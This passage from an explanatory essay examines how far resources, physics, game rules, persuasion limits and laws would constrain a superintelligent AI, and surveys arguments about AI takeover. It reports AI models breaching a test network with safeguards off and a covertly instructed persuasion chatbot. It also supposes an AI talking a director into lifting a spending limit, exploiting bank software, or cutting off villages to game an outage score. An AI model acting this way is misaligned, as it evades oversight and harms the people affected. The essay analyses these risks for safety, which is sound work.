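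Money would then hardly limit the production of humanoids, but the supply of gears would. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras and batteries are plentiful.

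Factories also take time to build or convert. A car plant in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, but similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. Converting an existing car factory takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Denain and Rivière also looked at how industries responded to sudden demand. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with the government paying. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million.

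Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI. Much of the difference arises because Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary people would manage the expansion and mostly left out robots that build robots. An agent with perfect plans could therefore exceed their estimate. But the early delays would affect it too, because it would start with the same factories and stock of gears.

### Distant limits and near ones

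Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the energy needed to build things among the limits on any superintelligence, but add that such limits rarely settle whether it could do a particular thing, such as restore a past climate. One reason is that most limits of fundamental physics are far from anything people do today. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs a few pounds, while a rocket launch costs more than £1,000 per kilogram. Today's computers are even further from the limits on computation, such as Landauer's and Bremermann's.

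Current technology is much closer to a few other physical limits. Signals in a fibre travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, so no invention can cut the time a message takes between London and Sydney by more than about a third along the same route. Turning iron ore into steel takes at least 7 megajoules per kilogram, and steelmakers use about 20, so even a perfect process would save only about two-thirds of the energy.

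Most delays in real projects today come from shortages of parts, machines, electricity or finished buildings. These shortages can be eased, and good planning can ease some of them quickly. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence got robots with simple grippers to do high-precision tasks, so better software made up for cheaper hands. If a better design halved the number of gear reducers in a humanoid, the present supply would be enough for a million robots a year instead of 500,000.

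## Rules and other people

A better design can get more use out of a limited supply of gears, but no plan can give a chess player an extra bishop. The rules of a game determine what both players can do, so they also limit what even a perfect plan can achieve. In small games, that limit is easy to work out.

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile of six, and whoever takes the last coin wins. A player who faces one or two coins takes them all and wins. A player who faces three has to leave one or two, so she loses. A player who faces four or five can leave three and win. The first player faces six and has to leave four or five, so even with a planning oracle she loses to any opponent who knows to leave three.

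Working back from the end in this way gives a position's *minimax value*, the best result that a player can guarantee whatever her opponent does. If V(s) is the value of position s to her, and s′ stands for any position one move later, then

V(s) = the largest V(s′) on her turn, or the smallest V(s′) on her opponent's turn.

In rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, a predictable player can always be beaten. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game still has a minimax value if the players may choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, and a player can guarantee it on average by choosing among the three shapes at random with equal probability.

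### What perfect play earns

Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers does too. An agent with perfect plans could therefore only draw against an opponent who made no losing mistakes. Even before the proof, the best human play left very little room for improvement, since the top player, Marion Tinsley, lost fewer than ten serious games in 45 years.

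A good planner can get much more than the minimax value from a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent in tic-tac-toe marks squares at random. If the oracle's owner starts in a corner, seven of the eight possible replies let her force a win. A sound player could draw by replying in the centre, but a random player who does so still loses 23 times out of 24. The owner therefore wins with probability 191/192. Because the opponent is part of the environment, the ceiling depends on how the opponent plays, even when the rules stay the same.

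Against a truly random opponent at rock-paper-scissors, every strategy wins, draws and loses a third of the time each, so an agent with perfect plans does only as well as someone who always shows rock. But few people are that random, and an agent can exploit any bias. If someone shows rock 40% of the time and each other shape 30%, always showing paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%.

In roulette the opponent is a wheel. With a single zero it has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one number pays 35 times the stake. The average result per pound is

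(1/37) × 35 − (36/37) × 1 = −1/37,

a loss of 2.7%. The other standard bets have the same average, and no system of raising or lowering the stakes changes it. If the goal is to have as much money as possible on average, the oracle's advice is to stay away from the table.

Planning matters even here if the goal is different. Suppose a woman has £100 and urgently needs £200. If she puts it all on red, she succeeds 48.6% of the time. If she bets £1 at a time on red until she has £200 or nothing, she succeeds about once in 224 attempts, because she stakes far more money in total at the same bad odds.

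### Chess with a missing piece

The best chess program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. Games in which the program starts with fewer pieces show roughly how much material this difference in skill can offset. Players usually value a knight at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, with small handicaps such as a missing pawn. It drew three and won one. In 2020 Komodo played six games against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and Smerdon won 5–1. At those speeds, Komodo could make up for a missing pawn against a grandmaster, but a missing knight was far too large a handicap.

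Minimax, which assumes that the opponent replies perfectly, is a poor guide for the side that starts a knight down. That side almost certainly loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so every move has the same value. To have a chance, it has to choose the moves that a human opponent is most likely to answer badly. Developers of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero have built versions that do this by keeping pieces on the board and the position complicated. These versions have beaten grandmasters in very fast games after starting without a knight, and they can beat many club players after starting without a rook or even a queen.

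Much of this depends on the clock. In a 40-move game with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, a person has 6.5 seconds for each move. At Smerdon's time control he had about 32 seconds, which is often enough to notice a trap. So how much material a program can give away varies with the time control, even against the same person.

A weaker Go player can be given a handicap of extra stones at the start, each worth roughly 14 points on a board with 361. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and won. Lee Sedol played two games with the same handicap against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019 and won one of them. Top professionals now seem to need two or three stones for an even match. Before such programs existed, Go players liked to guess how many stones a professional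 would need against God, and a common answer was three or four. If that was about right, people were already fairly close to perfect play, but nobody has solved the game, so the true number is unknown.

A program can be far above human level and still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games without a handicap. He exploited its tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that formed a ring, a weakness researchers had found by training another program to attack KataGo. A planning oracle would have no such weakness, so people's results against today's programs don't always show how they would do against perfect play.

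### What handicaps say about other conflicts

Skill can make up for missing resources, but only up to a point. In chess, even a perfect planner with only a king left will almost always lose to an opponent who has a king and queen and knows how to force checkmate. Anyone who thinks a brilliant agent could defeat a much better-equipped opponent has to explain why the agent's situation is different.

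How much material skill can make up for also differs from game to game. A great deal of skill can make up for about a pawn in slow chess, perhaps a knight in fast chess, and nothing in tic-tac-toe against a sound player. So nobody can use chess to estimate how many soldiers, factories or dollars an AI could do without.

Chess leaves out most of what decides real conflicts. Both players see the whole board, take turns and cannot buy extra pieces. Outside games, an agent may prepare in secret, act many times before anyone responds, or spend years earning money, so that its handicap may be gone before the conflict starts. Other differences favour the side with more resources. People can call in allies, cut off the power or refuse to engage. A chess program also practises millions of games under exactly the right rules, while someone planning a conflict has to guess many of the rules and usually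 gets one attempt.

Hutter suggests that near the upper limit of skill, an agent only slightly better than another might still win everything, as a sprinter can win a race by a fraction of a second. He calls the analogy weak, and it is, since most of life isn't winner-take-all. But it does show that outcomes can differ greatly even when there is little room left to improve in skill.

### A rule and its implementation

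The loss of 2.7% at roulette depends on the rule that every pocket is equally likely. A real wheel, with a ball rolling round a track, only approximates that rule. In 1961 the mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a computer small enough to wear under clothes. One of them timed the ball and the wheel with switches in his shoe, and the computer predicted roughly where the ball would land. They estimated an average gain of 44% per bet, but the wires kept breaking.

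A roulette player who can time the wheel could win far more than one who treats it as random. Similarly, "only the owner can open this door" describes what a lock should do, but a burglar faces the actual lock, which may have a fault, and can also try the hinges or the window. The speed of light has no such weakness, because no one built a mechanism to enforce it.

Mathematical proofs can make software much safer, but a proof covers only the system as modelled. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved that an eavesdropper could not learn this key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make a phone install the same key twice by repeating one of the messages. The phone then restarted its encryption and reused parts of it, the same mistake that breaks a one-time pad. The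 proofs were correct, but they didn't model when a device installs the key.

The hardware can also differ from the model. A proof about a program normally assumes that a memory chip keeps each value until the program changes it. In 2014 researchers showed that rapidly reading one row of a chip many times could change bits in the next row. Engineers can add such effects to their models once they know about them. The proofs are still useful because they rule out whole classes of error, so an attacker has to look for an assumption that is false.

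Recent AI models are good at this kind of search. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately left a way in. The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave them a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months on the network and expected it to hold for much longer.

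An older OpenAI model failed on the same network in every attempt. An attack can fail because of the attacker's limited ability as well as the network's security, so anyone who had tested only that model might have wrongly concluded that the network was secure when a complete break-in was already possible.

### Persuading a stranger

Most large plans also need other people to agree to something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models persuade people compared with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

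| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they studied what the AI would have written in their place. In the main analysis, no individual human did better than the AI's average.

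The AI also did better when money was at stake. In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

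If the owner of a planning oracle had to type the messages herself, she would face the same restriction as the slowed-down AI. The oracle's words would presumably be better than the AI's, but nobody knows how much difference the best 54 words would make.

Typing faster than today's AI would help only a little, because the other person still has to read. Reading six 294-word replies at 250 words per minute takes about seven minutes, which is half of a typical conversation. Making more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. Restricting the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved. If the same pattern held above 37 claims, doubling them to 74 would add only another 2.6 points.

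Much of the effect fades within months. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift.

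### Eight weeks of hints

Participants in that study had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

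The open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. It mentioned the payment in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the argument, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to work and money and added features that encouraged such conversations. When the argument did appear, it was a passing remark of about 54 words, a much weaker case than a whole discussion. The researchers estimated that people who saw it changed their views only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation.

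The hints also made users find the covert chatbot slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American elections of November 2026 and found none. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and 1.7% of the voters replied. Even if a conversation moved each person who replied by 13 points, the average over everyone texted would be only 0.2 points.

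Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and that the Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation, and a real effect of half a point wouldn't show when polls are wrong by four points for other reasons.

### A ceiling or today's level?

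The 13 points in the first study are clearly not the upper limit. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that some were more persuasive than others. If all the models had reached the limit, they should have been equally persuasive. In an earlier paper, Hackenburg and other researchers had themselves left the question of an upper limit for future work.

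AI Impacts suggested in 2023 that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, partly because some of what a person does may be unpredictable. It proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not done so. The newer experiments only partly fit this suggestion. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large effect for a fifteen-minute conversation. But many participants probably didn't feel strongly about these policies, and people may be much harder to persuade about how to vote or what to do with their life savings.

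A planning oracle could also beat the 1-point result. The researchers told the chatbot to make its case at most once in any relevant session, and they didn't train a model for the task. An oracle could find better openings, but it could not create more time in which a person wants to talk about politics. It would still have to choose between a stronger argument and a smaller risk of discovery.

People can also change how they respond once they know something about the persuader, much as Bob does in Chicken. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their side made it less persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues report that merely labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive.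 People seem to resist persuasion more when they suspect a motive than when they only know who wrote the message.

All of these experiments tested argument by text between strangers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. An agent with a practical goal can also pay people, for example by hiring a driver at the usual rate to move a van across town, without changing anyone's mind. Its ability to get people to do things is therefore greater than its ability to change their opinions, and for many ordinary tasks it depends more on money than on eloquence.

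### Laws and permissions

Even an agent with plenty of money would have to wait for permission to do many things. The developer of a typical American power project that opened in 2023 had applied to connect it to the electricity grid about five years earlier, although builders can put up a large solar farm in a year or two. A planning oracle could pick the site with the shortest queue and fill in every form correctly the first time, but it would still have to wait for officials and engineers to study its request.

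Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little of a project's time design can take. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, about two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The American regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Testing and production took nearly all of the eleven months between. The regulator's final review took less than three weeks, compared with the usual ten months or so for a new drug. The rules allowed a faster procedure, and officials were willing to use it in an emergency.

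People can also change the rules. Amending the US Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, now 38. The states took 100 days in 1971 to approve the amendment that lets 18-year-olds vote, but they took from 1789 to 1992 to approve one that delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election. The procedure was the same both times, so how hard it is to change a rule depends mostly on how many people want the change and how badly.

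When a change needs everybody's consent, slightly better persuasion can greatly raise the chance of success. A new European Union treaty needs approval from all 27 members. If each member has a 95% chance of approving, independently of the others, the treaty has a 25% chance of passing. Better drafting that raised each member's chance of approving to 99% would raise the treaty's chance to 76%.

Requiring several independent checks protects institutions against fraud by the same arithmetic. Suppose a forger can fool one clerk 20% of the time. If a payment needs the signatures of three clerks who check it separately, she succeeds 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same forged document, she may succeed nearly 20% of the time. The three-signature rule depends on the checks being independent, just as a proof about software depends on its assumptions.

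Some agents avoid a rule by going where it doesn't apply. Nevada banned devices like Thorp and Shannon's in 1985, but in 2004 the London police let three gamblers keep £1.3 million they won at the Ritz casino. The police suspected them of predicting the roulette wheel with a laser scanner, but concluded that they had broken no law. An agent may also break a rule and accept the penalty. If the only penalty is a £1,000 fine and one offender in ten gets caught, breaking the rule costs an offender £100 on average. Lawmakers can make the penalty much harsher by adding the loss of a licence or a prison sentence.

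Institutions also increase how much an agent can achieve if it follows their rules. The owner of a planning oracle can hire a hundred bricklayers she has never met because they expect a court to make her pay them. If she cheats them, she may save a month's wages but will find it harder to hire anyone later.

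## What the limits imply for advanced AI

The owner of a planning oracle still needs bricklayers, permits and time, and so would an advanced AI. Some people find this reassuring, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No AI can do better on average than a planning oracle with the same information and actions.
2. In the tasks that decide who holds power, such as strategy, politics and persuasion, even a planning oracle would do only slightly better than people do.
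3. So even a superintelligence could not overpower humanity.

The opening claim is close to a theorem, apart from the exceptions that arise when other people know about the oracle. Most of the dispute is about whether the ceiling in these tasks is that low. The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that the AI would have about the same information, numbers and resources as the people it competes with.

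### Long-range plans and Swedish army tests

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that better thinking helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. People can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits, but they can't confidently judge a ten-year company strategy until they have tried it. Over such periods, events are so unpredictable that even the most sophisticated analysis hardly beats simple rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human one, but an AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most.

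They add that an AI seeking power would face people who also have AI help. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If most of AI's benefits come from the engineers, both firms get those benefits.

Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests, where the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2:

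| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Heads of companies with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

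The average head of a large company scored higher than only about 80% of men on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may help less in chaotic conditions, but points out that good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find and use. A trade-off between intelligence and another quality that leaders need, such as charisma, would also produce these data.

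Even without such a trade-off, selection for many qualities gives the same result. Suppose a board picks the best of a thousand men by adding up sixteen independent and equally important qualities, one of which is intelligence. The winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in each, which is close to the Swedish figure for large companies, even though more intelligence would always help. In the Swedish data, scores also rise with the size of the company, and larger companies presumably face harder long-range decisions. The data cover only humans, so they can't show what an intelligence far outside the human range would achieve.

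Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train an AI to pursue distant goals. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a 100-step task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it will finish only 0.6% of the time and so will rarely get a reward to learn from. They noted that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had worked poorly outside games and other simple settings. By 2026 it played a major role in training language models, according to Genewein and colleagues, so this obstacle looks smaller than it did.

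### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, but people have become far more powerful because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI might similarly be highly capable but have little power if people give it little access to the world.

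Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 persuasion experiments, in which an AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, are partial evidence against the prediction about persuasion. The evidence is only partial because giving away a few more pence of a bonus does little harm to a person's interests.

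Capability is different from power, but that is reassuring only if capability doesn't easily turn into power. An AI that can break into computer networks can get access that nobody gave it. An AI that does useful work can also gain power with everybody's consent, because people save effort by letting it handle more of their money and decisions.

A broader reason to expect a low ceiling would be that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, a possibility Hutter raised but doubted. Sotala argues against it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* The width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains, which also use a lot of energy and send signals slowly. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at the human level.

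Even if the benefits ran out there, a machine could have the same thoughts faster. Hutter distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If more and more matter were turned into computers, he expects that people would soon have to compete with the computers for resources and would probably be forced to flee.

### Forecasts 300 days ahead

Sotala's main evidence against a low ceiling comes from Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, which asked people to predict, for example, whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The organisers used the *Brier score*, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, and gives 0.5 to anyone who always says 50%. In the first year the best forecasters, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Giving every correct answer a probability of 65% would score about 0.25, and 57% would score 0.37.

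The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special expertise in the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala infers that a modest improvement in method can extend useful prediction a long way. An AI could go further by investigating many possible causes at once, whereas people can keep only about three in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop.

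Barak and Edelman also cite Tetlock, for his advice not to waste effort on questions so cloudy that sophisticated models do no better than chance. The two uses of his work are compatible, because skill clearly matters a great deal when forecasting 300 days ahead, but these questions don't test whether it matters for plans that take ten years.

Sotala also cites a 50-year American study of unusually talented young people. Even within the top 1% of ability, the top quarter were about twice as likely as the bottom quarter to earn a patent (7.5% against 3.8%) and more than seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university (3% against 0.4%). This suggests that more intelligence continues to help even at the top of the human range, at least in science and invention, though the study is weaker evidence about politics.

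Sotala agrees that no AI could make one master plan for world conquest that covers every possibility. But chess experts can't work out a winning line from the first move either. They beat novices by responding better to each new position, and an AI could similarly adapt to events faster than its human opponents. Barak and Edelman are counting on specialised AI tools that could detect such an AI and respond to it, but Sotala leaves open how much these tools would help people.

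### Numbers, speed and small advantages

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say how. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. They also compare humanity to Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive. The Aztecs could have guessed that such large ships carried many warriors, but not that the warriors had guns.

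This comparison is a good reason to distrust any list that claims to cover every way an AI could attack. It is less convincing as evidence that a decisive new weapon exists, since even an agent with perfect plans can do only what physics allows and people haven't blocked. The Spaniards also had guns, horses and local allies, in addition to better plans.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman plans. He assumes that each AI is only about as capable as a person. Training such a system takes so much computing power that, he estimates, the same computers could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, hire people and acquire more computers.

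Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion, enough in principle to run that many copies of today's AI for each one running now. Newer models may need more computing power per copy, so the real number could be much lower. The copies could also share what they learn almost instantly, while a human expert spends years teaching a successor.

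Karnofsky's argument doesn't contradict the theorem about the oracle, because the ceiling on what an agent can achieve depends on the information and actions available to it. A hundred million copies of an AI can watch and act in a hundred million places, so their ceiling is much higher than one person's. They would still need electricity and computers, which people could try to cut off.

A small advantage over people who are already close to the ceiling can still decide a conflict, because the outcome depends on how the opponents compare with each other. Suppose a game involves so much luck that perfect play wins only 52% of rounds against a skilled person, who is therefore very close to the ceiling. Over 1,000 rounds, the perfect player wins a majority about 89% of the time, and over 10,000 rounds almost always. If a single round decides everything, the same advantage is worth very little.

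Conversely, two opponents may be evenly matched even when both are far below the ceiling, so Barak and Edelman are right to compare an AI with people who have AI tools of their own. But their conclusion holds only if those tools keep up and people use them in time, and a low ceiling would not guarantee either.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggests the more useful question of how much extra intelligence would add to a project if everything else stayed the same. Economists ask this about labor and land when they estimate how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei also asks what else limits a project that already has plenty of intelligence.

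He lists five factors. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics, where better thinking can't replace a larger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose laws and safety rules, or are slow to change their habits. And physical laws, such as the speed of light limit, can't be broken.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend two thinking and eight waiting for experiments and trials. Instant thinking would cut this to eight years, making the project only 1.25 times as fast. Amodei expects a larger speed-up over longer periods, because intelligence can also reduce the waiting. For example, scientists might learn to test in a dish what they now have to test in animals. He thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speed-up of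 about ten times. To finish this drug ten times as fast, researchers would have to cut the eight years of waiting to one at most. They could also speed up progress as a whole by running ten times as many projects at once, if they had enough laboratories and patients.

Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on a superintelligence into six groups. The table below summarises them, and its last column applies each one to a treatment that would stop ageing.

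| Limit | What it covers | Stopping ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the energy and speed of computation, the information that fits in a space | Rules out no known approach |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough | Mice take two or three years to age, and people take decades |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and others take time, energy and materials | A treatment may have to reach trillions of cells |
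| Ignorance | Missing knowledge and imprecise measurements, which limit prediction and control | Nobody knows how much each kind of damage matters |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too much computation, at least in the worst case | An approximate solution may be good enough |
| Logic | Questions that no program or proof can settle | No obvious effect |

Such a list shows what could make the treatment slow or difficult, but as Genewein and colleagues caution, it can't settle whether the treatment is possible. The reassuring argument has the same gap, because although many limits apply to a superintelligence, nobody has shown that any of them would stop it from overpowering people.

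### Where AI has advanced fastest

If ceilings are low mainly because information is missing, AI should improve fastest at tasks where all the information is already available. In 2017, Sotala similarly thought that an AI could master mathematics and software security with little outside input beyond searching for relevant material, but that physics would probably need new experiments.

Mathematics and software have both gone as he expected. AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. In software, Genewein and colleagues report that an AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it than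 they should have. In both cases the AI had the complete code and could test its work by running it.

In medicine, AI systems can now suggest and compare new uses for existing drugs, but researchers still have to test the drugs on patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months. The results of a twelve-week trial with 71 patients appeared in a journal in 2025. Better AI could shorten the design stage further, but the later work took most of the time.

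Robots can fold laundry and assemble boxes, but they learn an object's weight, stiffness and friction only by handling it, and people have recorded far less of such experience than of written language. In hurricane forecasting, AI has added about a day of useful warning, which is valuable but a much smaller change than in mathematics.

These comparisons fit the prediction, but most of them also fit another explanation, which is that AI learns quickly where its answers are easy to check. A computer can check a proof or a program within minutes. Sotala describes a similar pattern in people. The psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants develop real expertise, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't, partly because the first group gets quicker and clearer feedback on its judgements.

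Weather forecasting helps to separate the two explanations, easy checking and missing information, because forecasters have decades of records and can check every forecast within days. If easy checking were all that mattered, AI should have transformed weather forecasting as much as it has mathematics. Instead, AI has improved forecasts within limits that the missing information helps to explain. Both factors probably matter, but a single case can't show how much each contributes.

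The pattern weakens the reassuring argument, since software helps determine who holds power. Banks, factories, power stations and armies all run on it. How much an attacker can achieve against a computer network depends on the network's flaws, and AI is already good at finding those. But owners can use the same skill to limit attackers, because even a perfect attacker gains nothing from a flaw that has already been repaired. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will help people build far more software with mathematical proofs of its security. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend partly on how fast people install the repairs.

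### Restricting what an AI can see and do

An AI's owners can limit what it achieves, without making it less intelligent, by removing some of its actions or observations. This leaves it with only some of its original policies, and the best result from those can never be better than the best from the full set. The worst harm can't be greater either, so the restriction limits the damage the AI can do however well it plans.

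Suppose a company uses an AI to pay its bills, and the bank limits payments to £1,000 a day. In 30 days the AI can move at most £30,000, even with a planning oracle. But the limit also prevents the AI from paying an urgent £5,000 bill.

The limit holds only if it covers everything the AI can do. If the AI can write to the finance director, it may persuade her to raise the limit, and if the bank's software has a flaw, the AI may get round the limit without asking anyone. Withholding information is harder still, because a good planner can work out some of what its owners have left out. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Deleting the names from medical records that include these details may therefore not hide who the patients are.

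Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, an old rule in computer security. Barak and Edelman would also restrict AI systems to short-term goals and use some of them to watch the others. Both ideas rely on owners keeping the restrictions in place even when removing them would save money.

### Perfect plans for the wrong goal

Limits on an agent's actions matter even more because people find it hard to state what they want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when an agent optimises a fixed goal that only approximates what its designer wants. They call a goal *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

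One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular tests. To see how such a goal can fail, suppose the score counts only household outages, of which there are 10,000 a year. Trimming trees near the power lines would reduce them to 7,000, and replacing old cables would reduce them to 4,000. Permanently disconnecting the remote villages where most faults happen would reduce them to 2,000, because a house without a connection can't have an outage. A weak planner that considers only the trees would do some good, and a better one would replace the cables, but a perfect planner would cut off the villages because that leaves the fewest outages.

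Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, like a robot that topples over because its controller is untrained. The second is extremely competent but pursues a goal unrelated to its designer's wishes, so it may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

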